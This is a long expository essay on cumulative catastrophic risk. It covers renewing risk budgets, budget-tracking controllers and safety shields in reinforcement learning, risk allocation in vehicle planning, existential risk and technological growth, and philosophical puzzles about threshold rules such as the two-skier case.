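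The case for renewing a risk limit starts from the fact that nobody can undo a past risk. If two robots are identical except that one is new and the other has survived ten direct trips, they have the same options and the same chances, yet a fixed lifetime limit lets only the new one take the direct route. By Shapiro's principle this is a mistake, because the decision about the old robot depends on the chance of its destruction on trips it has already survived. The operator could also scrap the old robot and buy an identical one with a fresh risk budget, which would make nobody safer. Once a fixed budget is used up, it forbids any further risk, however small, even if the benefit is great.

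Operators who weigh risks using a penalty for failure instead of a limit on its probability also don't need to account for risks they have already survived. The delivery robot's threshold of 910 points, for example, is the same however many trips it has survived. Chong and colleagues prove a related result for limits on averages. When a suitable penalty on bad states makes the original plan optimal, the same penalty still gives the right action at every later state the plan can reach, and only the limit has to change. But such a penalty does not cap the total risk. If a 1% risk is worth taking this year and circumstances stay the same, it is worth taking in each of the next 29 years too. A penalty derived from a limit also depends on where the calculation started, as Carpentier and colleagues explain, so an operator who recalculates it every year from the full 1% is in effect renewing the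 limit each year.

The case against renewal is that the operator can foresee its effect in the first year. Accepting a 1% risk each year for as long as the system survives gives a total risk of 26% over 30 years. An operator who renews the limit every year carries out this plan, even if they would have rejected it at the outset. They can argue at every review that past risk no longer matters, because reviews take place only in runs that have survived. In the 26% of runs that fail, nobody is left to notice that the limit was too loose.

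The comparison of the two robots also leaves out why somebody set the limit. If the neighbours of a dangerous plant accepted it on the condition that the total risk would never exceed 1%, the years already survived used up part of that 1%. Staying within the remainder is no more an attempt to change the past than repaying the second half of a loan is. Option A after tails is justified in the same way, because only a policy that takes it can keep the average that the designer promised before the toss, even though it looks pointless to an operator who considers only the future.

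Renewal is therefore defensible for a limit on the hazard, where each year's benefits are supposed to justify that year's risk. Anyone who accepts such a limit should know the total risk it permits over time. Renewal is incompatible with a lifetime limit. An operator may have good reasons to continue after a lifetime budget has run out, for instance because the system has become more useful than expected, but continuing requires a new, higher limit.

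### Controllers that carry a budget

To follow a fixed limit, a controller has to keep track of what remains. The failure flag used for joint chance constraints records only whether a run has already failed. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, add a number to the state instead. They permit at most $\Delta$ units of damage in any run, with probability one. If $D_i$ is 1 when step $i$ causes damage and 0 otherwise, the budget left after $t$ steps is

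$$K_t=\Delta-\sum_{i=1}^{t}D_i.$$

A simple example shows why the controller needs this number. One action earns a unit of reward and causes a unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. The best policy takes the damaging action $\Delta$ times and then stops. A policy that ignores the past can't depend on how many times that action has been taken, so the only safe policy of this kind stops at once and earns nothing.

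The policy that meets a limit of 5 on expected damage takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 each time. It causes 5 units on average, but more than 5 in about a third of runs and none in a sixth. The controller with a budget of 5 causes exactly 5 in every run.

Castellano and colleagues also calculate the smallest budget with which each action is safe. The calculation works backwards from possible later states and assumes the worst outcome each time, so it requires knowing which outcomes can happen but not how probable they are. To learn which can happen, the controller must try every action in every state often enough to see each possible outcome at least once. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the smallest probability of any outcome that can occur. Castellano and colleagues rightly call this efficient compared with estimating the probabilities.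 But suppose a system has 100 states and 10 actions, and its rarest outcome is a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million. Their formula then requires about 17 million trials of each action in each state to limit the chance of missing a possible outcome to 1%. Some of those trials would end in catastrophe, so the controller would have to run them in a simulator.

A budget of this kind shrinks only when damage occurs. It suits dents, because a robot that has driven for a year without a dent still has its whole budget. For a catastrophe, the only useful budget is zero, which rules out every action that carries any risk. When every action carries some risk, the budget has to limit the probability of failure instead, and it must shrink whenever the system takes a risk, even if nothing happens. *Vulcan* (2018), a planning algorithm for large decision processes, tracks risk this way.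 For each sequence of states that is still safe, it computes the risk of failure from the actions taken so far, and it restricts these sequences to keep the overall risk within the limit.

A controller can count dents, but it has to rely on a model for how much risk it has survived, because it cannot observe that directly. Suppose the delivery robot's model estimates the risk of destruction on each direct trip at 0.1% when it is really 1%. A lifetime risk budget of 10% then appears to allow 105 direct trips, but the true probability that the robot is destroyed during those trips is 65%.

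## How risk adds up over many episodes

A small risk per episode can become large over a system's lifetime. For a constant hazard $p$, the table gives the probability of catastrophe within $n$ episodes, $1-(1-p)^n$, with the sum of the hazards, $np$, in parentheses.

| Hazard per episode | 10 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% (10%) | 63.4% (100%) | 99.996% (1,000%) | almost 100% (10,000%) |
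| 0.1% | 0.996% (1%) | 9.5% (10%) | 63.2% (100%) | 99.995% (1,000%) |
| 0.01% | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0.995% (1%) | 9.5% (10%) | 63.2% (100%) |
| One in a million | 0.001% (0.001%) | 0.01% (0.01%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0.995% (1%) |

The true probability is never larger than the sum, which also counts episodes that a destroyed system never reaches:

$$\mathbb{P}(T\le n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{P}(T>k-1)\,p_k\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k.$$

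The sum of the hazards is close to the true probability of failure when the system is very likely to survive the whole series. If the hazards add up to $\sigma$, the true probability lies between $\sigma-\sigma^2/2$ and $\sigma$. If the sum is 1%, the difference is at most 0.005 percentage points, so a designer working to a small risk limit can just add up the hazards. If the sum is 100%, the error can be tens of percentage points. The sum is exact only if all the risk falls in a single episode.

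### Survival without an end date

If the hazard in every episode is at least some fixed value $p$ above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, whether the hazard is constant or varies. This is because the probability of surviving $n$ episodes is at most $(1-p)^n$, which tends to zero. Halving a constant hazard doubles the average number of episodes until catastrophe but does not make catastrophe any less certain.

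Catastrophe is avoidable only if the hazard falls, and it has to fall fast enough. As long as every hazard is below one, the system has a positive probability of surviving forever if and only if the hazards have a finite sum. The proof has two halves. Since $1-x\le e^{-x}$,

$$\mathbb{P}(T>n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_k)\;\le\;\exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k\right),$$

which tends to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, there is some episode $m$ after which the remaining hazards add up to at most one half. By the sum bound, a system that survives to that point has at least an even chance of surviving forever. It also has a positive probability of getting there, because each of the first $m$ hazards is below one.

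Even if the hazard falls with each episode, the chance of surviving indefinitely can be zero, depending on how fast the hazard falls. If the hazard in episode $k$ is $1/(k+1)$, it falls to about 1% by the hundredth episode, but the probability of surviving $n$ episodes is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to zero. If the hazard is $1/(k+1)^2$, the probability of surviving $n$ episodes is $(n+2)/(2n+2)$, which never drops below one half.

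### Three ways to divide a budget of 1%

An operator who expects 10,000 episodes and has a total risk budget of 1% can give each episode the same hazard $p$. Solving $(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.99$ gives $p\approx1.005\times10^{-6}$, slightly more than the one in a million found by dividing 1% by 10,000. This assumes that the operator knows the number of episodes in advance. If the system runs a million episodes at this hazard, the total risk rises to 63.4%. If it runs only 2,000, about four fifths of the budget goes unused.

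With no end date, the shares have to shrink. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, give a schedule for the steps of an endless run that works equally well for episodes. For a budget $D$, it allots to episode $t$ the share

$$p_t=\frac{6D}{\pi^2t^2},\qquad t=1,2,3,\dots$$

The shares add up to $D$, because the sum of $1/t^2$ over all $t$ is $\pi^2/6$. With $D=1\%$, the first episode may have a hazard of 0.61% and the hundredth about $6\times10^{-7}$. A schedule that falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/t^{1.1}$, also has a finite sum.

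| Episode | Equal shares over 10,000 episodes | Shares proportional to $1/t^2$ | Shares proportional to $1/t^{1.1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | $6.1\times10^{-3}$ | $9.4\times10^{-4}$ |
| 100 | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | $6.1\times10^{-7}$ | $6.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 10,000 | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | $6.1\times10^{-11}$ | $3.8\times10^{-8}$ |

The $1/t^2$ schedule gives 94% of the budget to the first ten episodes, when the operator knows least about the system. From the 78th episode it is stricter than equal shares, and by the 10,000th it allows a hazard of only about six in 100 billion, which nobody could demonstrate for a real machine. The slower schedule only delays this problem. Any schedule with a finite sum works only if the operator can keep making the system safer without limit.

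A third method, risk allocation, allows more risk where it improves the plan most. Ono and Williams introduced it in 2008, and *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) applies it to a small automated aircraft. The passengers want to fly from Provincetown to Bedford within 30 minutes, with a scenic detour, and accept at most a 0.001% risk of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The shortest path passes close to both, so a wider safety margin makes the flight longer. Earlier methods used Boole's inequality to split such a limit into equal shares, which Ono and colleagues consider too conservative. Their planner chooses the size of each share together with the route.

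In an invented example with a risk budget of 1%, accepting a risk of $r$ per cent near the storm saves $3\sqrt r$ minutes, while accepting the same risk near the no-fly zone saves $\sqrt r$ minutes. Splitting the budget equally saves 2.8 minutes. The best split, 0.9% near the storm and 0.1% near the no-fly zone, saves 3.2 minutes.

Risk allocation depends on accurate estimates of both risk and benefit. Ono and colleagues' planner assumes normally distributed disturbances, a linear model of the vehicle and a finite horizon. Optimising the shares can magnify the effect of an error, because the planner puts most of the budget where it expects the most benefit per unit of estimated risk. If the storm in the example is ten times as dangerous as the model predicts, the true risk is about 5.5% with equal shares and about 9.1% with optimised shares. An operator dividing risk among episodes must also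 predict what later episodes will offer. If most of the budget goes on today's storm, little remains for a more valuable flight next month.

### A shield with a budget for each step

Goodall and Belardinelli apply a divided budget to a learning system through a shield, a monitor that checks each action the system proposes and replaces it if it is too dangerous. The system has a task policy, which seeks reward, and a backup policy, which learns only to avoid unsafe states. At step $t$, the task policy proposes an action. The shield calculates the probability that the run ever becomes unsafe if the system takes that action and then follows the backup policy forever. If this probability is below the step's budget $\varepsilon_t$, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

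Under their theorem, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-D$, whatever the task policy proposes, if two conditions hold. The backup policy's own probability of ever failing must be below $D$ from every starting state, and the step budgets must satisfy $\sum_t\varepsilon_t\le D$. The idea is that every approved action leaves the backup policy able to keep the remaining risk below $\varepsilon_t$, so the total risk should be at most the sum of the budgets.

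The proof overlooks the risk that the backup policy takes before the shield approves its first action. Suppose that $D=1\%$ and the budgets follow the $1/t^2$ schedule, so that the first is 0.61% and the second 0.152%. The system starts in a dangerous place where even the backup policy has a 0.9% chance of failing at the first step, after which it would be perfectly safe. The shield rejects the task policy's first action and the backup policy acts. If the system survives, the shield can approve a second action with a risk of 0.15%. The total is

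$$0.9\%+0.991\times0.15\%\approx1.05\%,$$

which is above the limit. The same reasoning does prove a slightly weaker result, that the total risk is at most the backup policy's starting risk plus the sum of the step budgets. A designer can restore the 1% limit by subtracting the starting risk from the budget before dividing it.

The shield also has to calculate the risks correctly. If all the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the first training episode. If they must be estimated from data, Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that an action too dangerous in the long run is already too dangerous within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$. For example, a car that can no longer stop in time soon hits the obstacle, and a submarine that does not surface runs out of oxygen.

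The system needs a very large amount of data because the number of times it must try each action in each state grows with $(H^*/\varepsilon')^2$, where the permitted error $\varepsilon'$ has to be smaller than the step budget. With a budget of 1% spread equally over 1,000 steps and $H^*=100$, this factor alone exceeds $10^{14}$. The theorem for this case also allows a small probability of error at each step and adds these probabilities up over the run. If the error probability stays constant, its sum over an endless run is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing, so the designer also needs a schedule for dividing the total error probability among the steps.

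In simulated tasks with known transition probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with ProbShield, an earlier method that divides risk among the possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | Safety, RECREG | Safety, ProbShield | Return, RECREG | Return, ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
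| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more in all four tasks. Each method fell just short of the required safety in one task, by no more than the reported margin of error. The required levels allow 1% to 5% of runs to fail, so these tests provide little evidence about a limit of one in a million. In a test on the Atari game Seaquest, RECREG used a learned neural model of the game in place of known probabilities. It had higher returns than the comparison methods and a low rate of violations, but the guarantee there depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

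Goodall and Belardinelli find that equal step budgets are usually too conservative, because the check on each action counts the backup policy's entire future risk, including steps that will be counted again when later actions are checked. They suggest subtracting only the immediate risk at each step and adjusting the rest for survival, as in the residual-budget formula. The theorem covers only budgets fixed in advance, and this update, as they describe it, can let the total risk exceed the limit. Suppose an action has no immediate risk but leads half the time to a place with an unavoidable 1.8% risk and otherwise to a safe place. Its average risk is 0.9%, so the shield approves it under a 1% limit and leaves the budget at 1%. In the safe place, the shield can then approve an action with a 0.9% risk. The total risk is $0.5\times1.8\%+0.5\times0.9\%=1.35\%$.

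### Errors that add up during learning

Each time a learning system updates its policy, it may move from a policy that meets a limit to one that does not. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, bound the probability that this ever happens. Their algorithm uses recorded episodes to estimate each expected cost and how it would change with the policy, and then takes a step small enough to stay within the limits despite errors in the estimates. If there are $q$ limits and each estimate has a probability of at most $\eta$ of being too inaccurate, the probability that every policy through $H$ updates meets every limit is at least

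$$1-2qH\eta.$$

With one limit and $\eta=0.01\%$, the theorem guarantees at least a 98% chance of avoiding a breach over 100 updates, 80% over 1,000 and 0% over 5,000. The last figure is only a lower bound, so it does not mean that a breach is certain.

This decline is easier to prevent than a growing risk of catastrophe, because more data can make an estimation error as small as the designer likes, but not the chance that a gust of wind destroys an aircraft. The required number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of $1/\eta$, so reducing $\eta$ a hundredfold, to one in a million, takes about 50% more episodes if everything else stays the same. A designer could also shrink $\eta$ in proportion to $1/t^2$ and keep a guarantee over an unlimited number of updates.

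The guarantee also concerns whether policies meet their limits, and a policy that meets its limit can still fail. With a suitable choice of cost, the limit on expected cost ensures that an episode stays safe with a chosen probability, for example 99.9%. Suppose that the algorithm makes 1,000 updates with 100 fresh episodes each, and that every policy fails as often as its limit allows. Every policy complies, but each episode carries a 0.1% risk of failure, and the probability that the system survives all 100,000 episodes is about $10^{-43}$.

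### Choosing a horizon

The same objection applies to all these guarantees if they are meant to cover an endless future. Ono and colleagues point out that zero risk is often impossible, because some disturbance is always large enough to push a vehicle out of its safe region. If every available action carries at least some fixed, nonzero risk, no schedule can keep the total risk below 1% forever. This is also true of the shielding theorem, since a backup policy with such a minimum risk is certain to fail eventually.

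Even humanity's survival has a risk floor of this kind. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of causing human extinction. At that upper limit, natural hazards alone would use up a 1% risk budget in about 8,700 years. A designer can exclude hazards that the system does not cause, but the system's own risk floor remains.

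The usual response is to limit the total probability of failure over a finite number of episodes. If each episode carries a risk of at least $h$ and the total may not exceed $D$, the limit can hold for at most $\ln(1-D)/\ln(1-h)$ episodes, or roughly $D/h$. If the delivery robot's safe route actually has a one in 100,000 chance of failure per trip, a 1% limit allows 1,005 trips.

The horizon then becomes part of the limit. A system with a hazard of one in a million per episode meets a 1% limit over 10,000 episodes but not over 11,000. An operator who picks the horizon after measuring the hazard can make any system with a hazard below 1% per episode comply by choosing a short enough horizon, which may be a single episode. A date on which exposure actually ends, such as an aircraft's retirement, is easier to defend than one chosen for convenience. Even then, the policy may become reckless as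 the date approaches, as it did in the fishery.

A controller that replans at every step can exceed its total risk limit even if each plan stays within its own limit. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies controllers for automated vehicles that plan $N$ steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. Suppose that the total limit is $D$ over $T$ steps and each plan is limited to $DN/T$, an average of $D/T$ per step. A plan can have all its risk in the first step and none afterwards. If every plan is like this, each step the vehicle carries out can have a risk of $DN/T$, and the sum over $T$ steps is $DN$, which is $N$ times the intended limit. With a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps and plans of 50 steps, each plan may have a risk of 0.05%, and in the worst case the probability of a collision is 39%.

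To prevent this, Huang and colleagues keep a running budget. The controller adds a fixed allowance at every step and subtracts the risk of each action it takes, including the risk of an emergency stop if the next plan fails. This keeps the total risk up to time $T$ at or below

$$\rho_0+\beta T,$$

where $\rho_0$ is the starting budget and $\beta$ the allowance per step. With $\beta=0$, this is a limit for a whole task. With $\rho_0=0$ and $\beta=10^{-8}$, it is a limit of 1% per million steps, and nobody can mistake it for a limit on an endless run, because it passes 100% after 100 million steps. Huang and colleagues tested the method in two driving simulations and also ran it on an automated lorry. When the budget runs low, the vehicle stops, and their definition of safety counts a stationary vehicle as safe.

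### When standing still is also dangerous

If stopping is itself hazardous, caution can increase the total risk by prolonging exposure to that hazard, as when a lorry slows down on a level crossing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this argument to civilisation. They argue that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to develop faster, although they recognise that some technologies raise the risk of extinction and that campaigners have called for a pause in AI development for this reason.

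In their simplest model, the level of technology $A$ rises without bound, and the hazard per year, $h(A)$, is always positive and depends only on that level. The probability that civilisation is never destroyed is

$$S_\infty=\exp\left(-\int_0^\infty h(A_t)\,dt\right).$$

This is positive only if the integral is finite, which is the finite-sum condition in continuous time. The same integral can be taken over levels of technology instead of years:

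$$\int_0^\infty h(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}h(A)\,\frac{1}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed at which civilisation passes through level $A$. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Passing through a level twice as fast halves its contribution. If the integral is finite, any acceleration therefore improves the chance of survival. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain anyway, so a temporary acceleration cannot make things worse, and a permanent one may make the integral finite. Permanent stagnation holds the hazard at a positive constant and makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a world set back to 1924, which would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

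This conclusion depends on the horizon. Suppose that civilisation has to pass through a stage with a hazard of 0.1% per year and then one with a hazard of 1% per year. Each stage normally lasts 20 years, and civilisation is safe after the second.

| Path | Risk in the first 20 years | Risk over the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the first stage | 2.0% | 100% |
| Normal speed | 2.0% | 19.7% |
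| Double speed | 10.4% | 10.4% |

A 5% limit on risk over 20 years rules out the fastest path, even though that path has the lowest total risk over the whole future. For the first 110 years, staying in the first stage has a lower total risk than moving at double speed. The argument for speed therefore depends on the very long run, and someone who limits risk over a few decades can consistently reject it.

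Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the model does not explain why the future should ever become safe. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that writers have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that humanity is living through a temporary period of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner respond by adding a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. If the planner allows a fraction $x$ of the consumption $A$ that technology makes possible, consumption is $Ax$ and the hazard is proportional to $A^\alpha x^\beta$, where $\alpha > 0$, $\beta > 1$ and $\beta > \alpha$. Better technology raises the hazard for any fixed $x$, but a richer society can more easily give up a larger share of its possible consumption. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, and technology improves sixteenfold while the planner reduces $x$ from 1 to $1/8$, consumption doubles and the hazard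 falls to a quarter of its earlier level.

Whether a society would choose to do this depends on how much it values extra consumption once it is rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if this value falls quickly enough as it gets richer, the hazard under the best policy rises at first, then falls fast enough to leave a positive probability of surviving forever. This is a reason to expect a safer future under good policy, but it is weaker evidence about actual governments. They accept that extreme enough policy failures can make acceleration more dangerous.

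They also provide a counterexample to their own conclusion. In the first model, everything that affects the hazard speeds up, including vaccines and safety rules. Suppose instead that the hazard is $A_t/(1+t)^2$, where the denominator represents safety measures that improve independently of technology. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the integral is 2 and the probability of survival is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. If technology accelerates to $(1+t)^{1.5}$ while safety measures improve at the same rate as before, the integral is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. This case seems closer to many real proposals, because a company or government that speeds up one technology doesn't automatically speed up the institutions that control it.

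Another objection is that the danger may come from each step to a new level of technology, rather than from time spent at a level, as the model assumes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones that resembles Russian roulette, in which each new technology is an experiment with its own chance of disaster. Running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but stopping them lowers it. Similarly, if the delivery robot's danger comes from each encounter with the crowd, only cancelling trips reduces the total. Moving faster can also make each step more dangerous. If the hazard per year grows with the square of the speed, a civilisation that moves twice as fast spends half as long at each level with four times the hazard, so its total exposure to risk doubles.

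## Whether many permitted risks can add up to a forbidden one

A threshold rule permits an act if its probability of causing a forbidden outcome is below some number $t$, and otherwise forbids it, however much good the act would do. A joint chance constraint applied to each episode is a rule of this kind. With $t=1\%$, an operator may start an episode with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, then a second, and eventually a tenth. If the risks are independent, the ten episodes together have a risk of

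$$1-0.995^{10}\approx4.9\%.$$

The rule would forbid the same ten episodes if the operator proposed them as one act.

The verdict therefore depends on what counts as one act, which the operator usually decides. A month's deployment with a 4.9% risk fails the test, but ten three-day deployments of the same system pass it. If the risk is spread evenly over time, splitting a deployment works however dangerous it is. A deployment with a 90% probability of catastrophe passes if the operator divides it into 230 equal parts, because each part then has a risk just under 1%.

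### The two skiers

Philosophers have encountered this problem in absolutist moral theories, which hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such theories fail when people are unsure whether an act is of the forbidden kind.

In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A sniper can save each group only by shooting its skier. The sniper's moral theory requires killing a deliberate attacker to defend others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them unknowingly. The sniper can't tell which kind of person either skier is. The argument runs as follows:

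1. People are almost never certain what kind of act they are performing, so an absolute prohibition needs a rule for uncertain cases.
2. The rule cannot forbid every act that has some chance of being the forbidden kind, because that would forbid almost everything.
3. It cannot forbid only the acts that are certain to be of that kind, because that would forbid almost nothing.
4. The rule must therefore use a threshold $t$ between zero and one.
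5. Suppose that each skier, independently, has a probability slightly below $t$ of being innocent. The sniper ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second.
6. The probability that at least one skier is innocent is above $t$, so the sniper ought not to shoot both.
7. Anyone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both.

Suppose a sniper must not shoot a skier if the chance that the skier is innocent exceeds 5%, and each of two skiers independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot on its own falls below the threshold, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is $1-0.96^2$, or 7.84%, which exceeds it. The sniper therefore both ought and ought not to shoot the two skiers, a contradiction that Jackson and Smith blame on the absolute prohibition.

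Jackson and Smith also imagine a sniper skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. The rule forbids this shot because it is a single act with a 7.84% risk, but permits killing both skiers with two bullets. An operator who replaces one long deployment with ten short ones splits up the risk in the same way.

Absolutists also have to explain where the threshold comes from. Jackson and Smith (2016), in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, object that any particular value is arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. He imagines a person who would like to go to a ball game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Let $q$ be the probability that the person promised. Helping has probability $q$ of fulfilling an obligation, which an absolutist ranks above everything else. Going to the game has probability $1-q$ of being an enjoyable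 afternoon that wrongs nobody. If $q$ is at least one half, then for every level of value, helping is at least as likely as the game to turn out at least that well, and for some levels it is more likely, so the person should help.

This gives a threshold of 50% in the simplest cases. Tarsney admits that this looks far too lax for a judge who thinks a defendant has a 49% chance of being innocent, though he leaves room for stricter rules on other grounds. The threshold is no more useful as a limit on catastrophic risk, so a designer still has to choose the number.

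### Limits that no benefit can override

Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extends the argument to any theory in which one consideration outranks any amount of another. A safety limit that no benefit can override has the same structure, even if its designer has no moral theory in mind.

Huemer also makes the premise about combining acts more precise. If each of two acts is right whether or not a person performs the other, then performing both is right. This condition excludes cases in which the acts interact. For example, a technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires, but cutting both sets it off. Ten episodes with independent risks do not interact in this way, because the first nine do not make the tenth more dangerous.

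A threshold can also fail in the opposite direction, by requiring a combination of acts without requiring any of them individually. Huemer imagines a donor who believes that an artistic masterpiece outranks any amount of poverty relief. Two artists each need \$10,000, and each has slightly less than the threshold probability of producing a masterpiece. Giving to either one alone is a mistake, but giving to both is obligatory. A rule for buying safety equipment could have the same defect. Suppose an operator must buy any equipment that lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least one percentage point, whatever the cost. If two devices each lower the risk by 0.6 points, the operator may decline either one alone but must buy them as a package.

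One response is to apply the threshold to whole sequences of acts. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any criminal justice system. Suppose the permitted risk of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only defendants whose probability of innocence is at most one in 100,000. If a million convicted defendants were each at that limit, the chance that at least one was innocent would be 99.995%.

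The rule would also have to specify whose acts belong to the sequence. If the sequence includes all juries' decisions, each conviction raises the standard of proof for the next. If it includes only a jury's own decisions, one jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

The objection based on total risk is much weaker when the risk is of a catastrophe. A society that sometimes punishes an innocent person can continue, and may be better off than one with no courts. But a million episodes that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of ending everything will almost certainly end everything, so forbidding them is hardly absurd. This still leaves open whose acts belong to the sequence.

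### Separate claims and a shared catastrophe

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold by tying it to what each individual is entitled to object to. In the skiers' case, each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent and killed. No single person faces the 7.84% chance that at least one innocent skier is killed, so nobody has a complaint above the 5% threshold. On their view, the sniper may therefore shoot both, regardless of the number of bullets used.

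Huemer replies that the original problem returns whenever several acts endanger the same person. He also describes a soldier who can end a war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. The soldier can shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, bomb a building with a 10% chance that all 500 occupants are innocent, or have a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, which is certain to kill a million innocent people. If the rule limits each person's risk of wrongful death to 10%, it forbids the shooting but permits the destruction of a city.

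The defence by Aboodi and colleagues depends on different acts endangering different people. The table shows how ten acts, each with an independent risk of 0.5%, affect a group of ten people.

| Who is at risk | Highest total risk to any one person | Chance that someone is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| A different person in each act | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| The same person in every act | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| All ten people in every act | 4.9% | 4.9% |

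The last row is a shared catastrophe, where each person's risk equals the risk of the whole series, so anyone can object to the series on their own behalf. If people may object only to one act at a time, whether the series is permitted again depends on how the operator divides it into acts. The individual defence therefore either becomes a limit on the whole series or fails.

### Judging choices and judging plans

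Tarsney himself replies that absolutists should judge each choice separately and deny that a series has any moral standing beyond that of its parts. The sniper may then shoot both skiers. He argues that shooting both with one bullet still counts as two choices, because the sniper could have spared either skier. But if the only options are to shoot both with one bullet or to spare both, the sniper faces a single choice, and the threshold forbids shooting. So the sniper may kill both with one bullet only if it was also possible to shoot them separately. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive and admits that he has no complete method for counting choices.

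This reply is consistent even for a shared catastrophe, but it gives no protection. The rule permits an operator who makes a fresh choice before each episode to run 1,000 episodes at a 0.5% risk each, although the probability of catastrophe across all of them is 99.3%. If a regulator had to approve all 1,000 or none, they would count as a single choice, and the rule would forbid them.

Tarsney also presents a chain of small steps that leads away from absolutism. It starts with one person who runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If that is permissible, a thousand people may each do the same, with different potential victims. Then one person may take all thousand risks over a lifetime, then all at once, then by pressing a single button. The chain ends with someone knowingly killing ten named people to save 10,000. He thinks the absolutist's least implausible option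 is to reject the step where a thousand separate choices become one.

Stopping the argument earlier, at the point where one person takes all the risks, would mean that people could use up a lifetime "moral risk budget", which he finds implausible. He also cannot think of a reasonable way to reject the step from one risk-taker to a thousand, but there is one when the risks are of a shared catastrophe. A thousand separate 1% risks kill about ten people on average while saving 10,000, whereas a thousand independent 1% risks of the same catastrophe leave only a 0.004% chance of avoiding it. So even if one person may take such a risk, it does not follow that a thousand people may.

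Other defences concern combinations of acts. Patrick Hawley proposes in *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) that we eliminate every option above the threshold, including combinations, and then choose the best remaining option. Under this rule, the sniper would shoot only one skier. Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that absolutists can answer their critics using ordinary expected utility theory. Their defence still needs a principled account of whether morality evaluates single acts or whole sequences.

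Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* gives a more general result about rules that judge each act by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without comparing it with the alternatives. No such rule can do all four of these: give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that are not certain to do wrong, and treat equivalent acts alike however someone describes them. A threshold rule of this kind also fails when every option exceeds the threshold. If a robot on an icy road must choose between a 2% and a 50% risk of destruction, a 1% threshold forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the smaller risk.

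Lee-Stronach describes two alternatives. The first ranks options by how well they avoid the wrong and considers benefits only to break ties. If the wrong is a catastrophe, a one-in-a-trillion difference in risk then outweighs any benefit. The second gives each additional benefit less value, so that all the benefits together never outweigh the wrong.

A cap on total benefits prevents the operator from gaining by dividing a deployment. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 1 unit and all benefits together are worth less than 0.01. An episode with a 0.5% risk can be worthwhile if its benefits are worth 0.006. Later benefits can then add less than 0.004, so a second episode with the same risk is not worthwhile. Any plan with a total risk of 1% or more is worse than doing nothing, however the operator divides it. The designer has to explain why a benefit to one person should count for less because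 other people have already benefited. Lee-Stronach's answer is that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. This answer suits the case of a society that tortures a child for the happiness of others better than the case of a delivery company weighing the risk of an accident.

Defences based on judging whole plans therefore still work when the same catastrophe would affect everyone, but they need a way to decide which acts belong to a single plan.

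### Small chances and the choice of viewpoint

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit lists ignoring very small chances as one of several mistakes in moral mathematics. He argues that people should not ignore them when the stakes are very high or when they will take the same chance very many times. His example is the design of nuclear reactors. Suppose that 100 reactors each have 1,000 components, and that each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then about 9.5% per day, but a designer who treated one in a million as zero would calculate the total risk as zero.

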